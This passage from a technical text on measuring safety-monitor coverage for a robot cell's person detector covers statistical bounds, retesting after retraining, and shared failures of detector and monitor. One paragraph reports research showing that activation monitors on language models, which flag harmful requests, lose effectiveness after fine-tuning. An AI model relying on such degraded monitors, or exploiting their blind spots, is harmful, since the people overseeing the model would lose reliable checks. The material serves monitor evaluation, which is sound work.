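If the engineers measure coverage separately for each kind of miss and weight the results by each kind's share of misses, the total is no longer a simple proportion, so the exact method above doesn't apply directly. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) examined this problem for fault injection in computers in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*. They questioned whether the normal approximation used in earlier work was valid, especially for systems with high coverage. That approximation adds the variances of the separate estimates and assumes the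 total follows a bell curve.

The normal approximation fails when a monitor catches all or nearly all of the staged misses. If the engineers stage 100 misses of each of the cell's three kinds and a new monitor catches all 300, each kind has an estimated variance of zero, so the approximation gives a lower bound of 100%. Even with one or two uncaught misses, the approximation wrongly treats the possible values of coverage as symmetric around the estimate, when coverage can't exceed 100% but can be well below the estimate.

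Powell and colleagues, and later Cukier and colleagues (1999), replace the approximation with a confidence region. This is the set of all combinations of coverages, one for each kind, under which the observed result would not be too surprising. The lower bound is the smallest weighted coverage in the set. In the example, the chance of catching all 300 misses is c₁¹⁰⁰ × c₂¹⁰⁰ × c₃¹⁰⁰, and the region contains every combination for which this is at least 5%. The weighted coverage is smallest when crouching, which makes up two thirds of misses, is the only kind with coverage below 100%. Coverage for crouching could then be as low as 0.05^(1/100), or 97.0%, which gives a weighted total of 98.0%.

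A simpler but more pessimistic method is to calculate a separate bound for each kind and take a weighted average of the bounds. For all three bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of about 98.3%, which gives a bound of 96.0% for each kind and for the total.

When some misses are uncaught, the engineers also need a rule for ranking results by how surprising they are. Cukier and colleagues compare three such rules. The only one they could compute in practice, based on a "vectorial statistic", was often more conservative than the other two. They therefore also tried Bayesian methods, which calculate the mean, spread and shape of the likely values of total coverage and fit a standard curve to them. In *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998), one of these methods was valid in both examples and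 much less conservative than the confidence regions, but still more conservative than using a plain random sample of all faults.

Newer methods are easier to use. Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang's *Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters* gives approximate intervals for weighted sums of proportions that need only percentiles of beta distributions. *One-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) adjusts one-sided bounds for skewness. All of these calculations treat the weights as known. If the engineers estimated the weights from 120 natural misses, they are uncertain too, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with other plausible weights.

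### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the engineers believed about coverage before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has the same effect as adding *a* caught and *b* uncaught imaginary misses to the data. If the monitor catches *x* of *n* misses, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), and the lower bound is the value that coverage exceeds with 95% probability under that distribution.

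| Prior | Bound if 10 of 10 are caught | Bound if 102 of 120 are caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact method) | 74% | 79% |
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 76% | 79% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 83% | 79% |
| Beta(95, 5), a developer who expects about 95% | 92% | 86% |

The first three rows agree with 120 real misses, but with only ten, even two priors meant to be neutral differ by 7 points. The developer's prior has the weight of 100 imaginary misses and gives a bound of 91% before any test, so ten real misses hardly change the bound. In the last column, this prior gives a lower bound of 86%, which is above the 85% the monitor achieved.

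A strong prior can be legitimate if it comes from real tests of the same monitor under similar conditions. But an assessor can't tell from the bound alone how much of it comes from the test rather than the prior, so the safety case needs to state the prior and give the exact bound next to it.

Kaur reports how much more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under another, which doesn't depend on a prior. If the monitor catches 29 of 29 misses, the result is (0.95/0.90)²⁹, or 4.8, times as likely with a coverage of 95% as with 90%. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should put the odds at about 5 to 1 in favor of 95%. The monitor would have to catch 43 misses in a row to shift the odds by a factor of 10.

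### Choosing the best of several monitors

Engineers who try several monitors on the test recording and keep the best one will overstate its coverage. Suppose eight monitors all have a true coverage of 80%, and their results on the cell's 120 misses are independent. The best of them will score about 85% on average through luck. Its ordinary 95% bound has about a 27% chance of lying above its true coverage. Real monitors tend to catch the same misses, which reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

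The cleanest solution is to choose the monitor on one recording and measure coverage on another. If there are too few misses for that, the engineers can divide the permitted 5% error by the number of monitors they tried. With eight monitors, each bound then needs 99.4% confidence. If the cell's monitor had been the best of eight, its bound would fall from 78.6% to about 75%.

Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, propose a more general method that uses a bootstrap to calculate valid lower bounds for several models chosen on the evaluation data. In their simulations, the bounds reliably reached the intended confidence. Evaluating several candidates also led to better final models than picking one in advance, especially with small samples. This supports including two or three monitors in the final test, as long as the bound accounts for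 all of them. Versions of one monitor with different settings count as separate candidates.

### Two routes to the uncaught-miss rate

Multiplying an upper bound on the miss rate by an upper bound on the uncaught share gives an upper bound on the uncaught-miss rate. With 120 misses in 10,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1.40%. The upper bound on the uncaught share is 21.4%, the complement of the 78.6% lower bound on the caught share. The product is 0.30% of encounters.

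The other way is to count uncaught misses directly. With 18 in 10,000 encounters, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.27%. This method is simpler, and its bound is tighter because it doesn't assume that both factors are at their upper limits at once. Multiplying two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence, since either bound could be wrong. Guaranteeing 95% this way requires 97.5% bounds on both factors, which raises the product to 0.32%.

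Measuring coverage doesn't save any time either if the same recording supplies both the miss rate and the coverage. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 encounters, and the safety case has to show that uncaught misses occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. Showing this directly takes about 300,000 encounters without an uncaught miss, or four years at 200 a day. Showing that coverage exceeds 99% takes 299 misses, which also take four years to collect.

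Coverage is still worth estimating when the misses can be collected outside ordinary operation. Actors could produce 299 staged misses in weeks, and a few months of ordinary operation could bound the miss rate. Engineers have long evaluated hardware this way. Arlat and colleagues combine coverage measured by fault injection with a separate model of how often faults occur. Saving time this way depends on the assumption that the monitor catches staged misses as often as natural ones, and calculating the bound doesn't test that assumption.

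Coverage is also better for comparing monitors on the same detector or for finding which kinds of misses a monitor fails to catch. A good detector with a nearly useless monitor can still have a low rate of uncaught misses, so counting uncaught misses directly wouldn't reveal how poor the monitor is.

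## Measuring again after the detector or the site changes

The palletising cell's 85% coverage applies to one detector, one monitor and one site. Suppose the engineers retrain the detector and run the same 10,000 encounters through it. The detector now misses 60 people instead of 120, and the monitor had caught all 60 of the misses that retraining eliminated. The monitor catches 42 of the remaining 60, so coverage has fallen from 85% to 70%. There are still 18 uncaught misses, so the cell is no less safe than before. An engineer who updated the miss rate but kept the old coverage would expect 60 × 15% = 9 uncaught misses, half the true number.

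The lower confidence bound on coverage falls from 78.6% to about 59%. It would no longer support a claim of 60% coverage in a safety case, even though nothing has become more dangerous.

With half as many misses, the cell becomes less safe only if coverage drops below 70%. If the monitor's alarms stay the same, this can happen only if the new detector misses people the old one found. Suppose retraining also adds five misses of people lying down, and the monitor catches none of them. Coverage is then 42/65, or 65%, and the 23 uncaught misses make the cell more dangerous than before, even though the detector misses little more than half as many people.

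### Five stages of a simulated driver

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observed such a reversal in simulated driving (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). A neural network learned by trial and error to drive through a virtual town, and they saved a copy at each of five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It used lidar and conventional software to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking when a crash was imminent.

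Each copy drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The first run had no monitor and ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If it could brake at any time, a false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would not show whether the monitor could handle it. They counted alerts before those two seconds as false alarms. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

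These are the results for the second and fifth stages:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

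With twice the vehicles, the fifth-stage controller crashed 26% less often than the second-stage one when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. With the monitor, the fifth-stage controller also crashed more often in the other three settings, although the 4% difference in default traffic could easily be chance. Averaged over the four settings, the coverage measured at the second stage would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth stage, but the observed rate was 0.174.

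In the model by Popov and Strigini, training changed the relative frequency of the different kinds of failure. The controller learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the situations in which it still failed were hard for the monitor. With twice the vehicles, the monitor also raised more false alarms, in 0.4% of time steps at the first stage and 0.8% at the fifth.

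Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists, and they don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. Their controllers were immature, and even the best one crashed every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. They call for repeated training runs to find out how common such reversals are. In their setup the monitor could only prevent crashes, whereas hard braking on a real road can cause one. Their task was driving, where a failure is a dangerous action, and a person detector may behave differently. They still conclude that engineers can't assume such reversals are rare when making a safety argument, and need to test the learned component and its monitor together after every change.

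### Monitors that read the detector's activations

The lidar monitor responded to a given scene the same way whichever controller was driving. Retraining the detector can degrade a monitor more if it reads the detector's activations, because retraining changes the monitor's input as well as the mix of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* criticises activation monitors for ignoring this. Its own monitor, based on fuzzy rules, can keep learning from the retrained detector's errors.

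The most systematic test of this problem was done on language models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple monitors on the activations of two models to flag harmful requests, personal data and two other conditions, then froze the monitors and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of 840 cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when combined with lower precision.

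AUROC understated the damage. Over all updates, the monitors' median AUROC for harmful requests fell by 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples. A person detector is a very different network, so these percentages won't apply to it. Even so, the cell's engineers should assume that an activation monitor needs a new test after any retraining, and probably a new threshold.

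Training a monitor afresh for each detector doesn't produce a constant coverage either. *LFA* compares four monitors on two detectors and two collections of driving images, with separate training for each combination. These are the shares of frames with a missed object that each monitor flagged:

| What the monitor reads | DETR, KITTI | Faster R-CNN, KITTI | DETR, BDD100K | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K |
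|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's scores | 82% | 69% | 58% | 84% |
| Last layer | 94% | 80% | 67% | 96% |
| Last layer, weak activations removed | 94% | 54% | 61% | 93% |
| Several layers (LFA) | 79% | 80% | 87% | 97% |

The last-layer monitor had one of the best results with DETR on KITTI but was 20 points behind LFA with the same detector design on BDD100K. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, so some of the variation may come from different thresholds.

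Smaller changes of scene can also affect a monitor's performance. The lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.736 on the scenes they used for tuning and 0.704 on other scenes from the same collection. They have not yet tested it on another dataset or detector.

### When detector and monitor fail together

A monitor can't catch a miss if the cause of the miss also makes the monitor fail. If the monitor and the detector use the same image, neither can detect a worker who is completely hidden behind pallets. A monitor that reads the detector's activations can catch a miss only if those activations contain some trace of the person. If the monitor and the detector were trained on the same photographs, they may both fail on clothing that didn't appear in them. This is probably why the second person detector that Schwaiger and colleagues tried as a monitor did so badly.

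Separate training data helps less than one might hope. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation of about 0.60. If two networks both fail at a rate *m* and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

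share of the first network's failures that the second also makes = m + ρ(1 − m)

With the cell's miss rate of 1.2% and an error correlation of 0.60, a second network used as a monitor would also fail on about 60% of the detector's misses, so its coverage would be only about 40%. If the two networks' errors were independent, its coverage would be 98.8%. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation down to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but still left the errors far from independent.

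Real sensors show the same pattern. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on the same street scenes and recorded which detectors found each object. Of the pedestrians, 28.4% were found by both detectors, 13.7% by only the camera, 20.8% by only the lidar, and 37.1% by neither. As a monitor for the camera, the lidar would therefore have caught 20.8/57.9, or 36%, of the pedestrians the camera missed, although it found 49% of all pedestrians.

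Much of this overlap probably comes from distant and hidden people, who are difficult for any sensor. Within 10 m, a range more relevant to a robot cell, the lidar found 84% of objects of all kinds and 72% of those the camera missed. The error correlation at that range works out at about 0.16, which would limit coverage to about 83% if both sensors had the cell's miss rate. The figures also depend on which two detectors the researchers chose.

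A second sensor doesn't help with faults that affect both channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives as examples software that freezes or delays frames before the system combines them, and calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor appears healthy. If the cell's camera and lidar feed the same computer, one software fault could make both show an outdated picture of an empty floor.

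Giving the monitor a different kind of sensor from the detector's still seems the best protection against failures they share, if the budget allows it. It also makes retesting easier, because a lidar that finds people on its own gives the same output on a stored recording whichever camera detector is in use. But its coverage has to be measured, since the monitor used by Terrosi and colleagues had its own sensor and lost coverage anyway.

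### Replaying the stored recording

After a software change, the engineers can reuse the original test recording if they kept the raw images and the developers didn't train on them. Training on the 120 known misses, which developers may be tempted to do, would make the detector look better on that recording than it is.

1. Run the new detector on the stored images, with the score threshold and tracker that the cell will use.
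2. Compare its output with the reference record, and sort the misses into those that remain, those that have gone and those that are new. If annotators marked positions only where the old detector had lost someone, they need to add positions for the new misses.
3. Run the monitor again, including any part that reads the detector's boxes or activations.
4. Measure the false-trip rate. If it exceeds the budget, reset the alarm threshold on separate footage before calculating coverage.
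5. Report the number of uncaught misses next to the coverage, with a bound on each, and review every new miss individually.
6. Record or stage more encounters for any kind of miss that has become too rare to measure.

Because both detectors run on the same recording, any difference in the results comes from the software, not from a busier week. But a replay can't show how people would have reacted to a robot using the new detector. In the recording, the robot slowed down when the old detector found someone, and workers may have changed their path in response.

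A much better detector may leave too few misses in the old recording. If it misses a tenth as many people, about 12 misses remain, and even if the monitor caught all 12, the lower bound on coverage would be only 78%. Collecting 120 misses again would take ten times as much footage.

The safety case may not need that much footage. With 12 misses in 10,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.19%, which is below the 0.27% bound on uncaught misses with the old detector. The cell would therefore meet its previous standard even if the monitor caught nothing.

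*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that full re-evaluation is often impractical and proposes keeping each update within a range of network weights where a chosen property provably holds. For the cell, a useful property would be that the new detector still finds everyone the old one found. The paper acknowledges that a guarantee based on a finite sample of inputs can fail in service, so the method could reduce retesting but not eliminate it.

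### Which changes require a new measurement

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a safety claim can become invalid without any visible fault. It recommends analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change and fully re-evaluating only after the larger ones. For the cell, the main question is whether the old recording still represents what the camera will record.

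| Change | What it can affect | Is a replay enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector weights or numerical precision | Which people it misses, and its activations | Yes |
| Detector score threshold or tracker | Which people it misses, and for how long | Yes |
| Monitor weights or alarm threshold | Catches and false trips | Yes |
| Robot speed or reach | Danger zone and alarm deadlines | Usually, after recalculating both |
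| Camera, lens or mounting | Every image | No |
| Lighting | Image quality and shadows | No |
| Layout of pallets and machines | Who is hidden, and where | No |
| Work clothing or crew | People's appearance | No |
| Tasks | How often people crouch or are hidden | Only if the kinds of miss stay the same |

Flight tests by Torens and colleagues show how much the camera's position and movement can affect detection. Their detector found 87% of the mannequins on the ground when the drone kept to its intended altitude, speed and camera angle. Over all the flights, including those outside these limits, it found only 51%. In another flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens. The blur hardly affected brightness, saturation or entropy, but the edge measure was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in flights without the tape. An image monitor without the edge measure would probably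 have missed the problem.

A change of tasks can raise the risk considerably while barely changing coverage. Suppose a new product raises the share of crouching encounters in the cell from 10% to 20%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary ones. If the miss rate and coverage for each kind of encounter stay the same, overall coverage falls only from 85% to 82%, but uncaught misses rise from 18 to 35 per 10,000 encounters. The engineers therefore need to update the overall miss rate as well as the coverage.

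A detector that keeps learning in service has no fixed coverage. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the effects of their own actions, successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe after the update. The survey also reports that there is still little direct evidence for automatic recertification of such systems. It would be safer for the cell to freeze the detector and release updates only after a replay.

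### What field logs can and cannot reveal

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends logging the time, model version, sensor configuration, action, reason for each intervention and result. With this log and some video, the engineers can count false trips, confirm which software was running and notice when the site changes. At the original rate of 102 catches per 10,000 encounters, a month with 6,000 encounters should produce about 61 catches. If it produced 90, that would be a clear sign that something had changed.

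The log isn't enough to calculate coverage, though. After the retraining, it would contain 42 catches per 10,000 encounters whether there were 49 misses at 85% coverage, 60 at 70%, or 120 at 35%. A lack of accidents is also weak evidence. The original cell had an uncaught miss about every three days, and most of these would pass without contact because the worker happened to stay clear of the arm.

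*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) attempts to fill this gap. It trains a second network to estimate, from the detector's internal response to a single unlabelled image, what share of objects the detector is finding under current conditions. This could warn the engineers that the miss rate has risen. But the estimate depends on the detector's own activations, so it may fail on the same people as the detector. The engineers would also need to check it again each time they retrain the detector.

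Measuring coverage in service still requires people to label a random sample of all encounters. If the engineers label 5% of the original cell's 200 encounters a day, they will find a dangerous miss about every eight days and one that the monitor didn't catch about every eight weeks. At that rate they can't detect a small drop in coverage, but they could detect a large one over several months.
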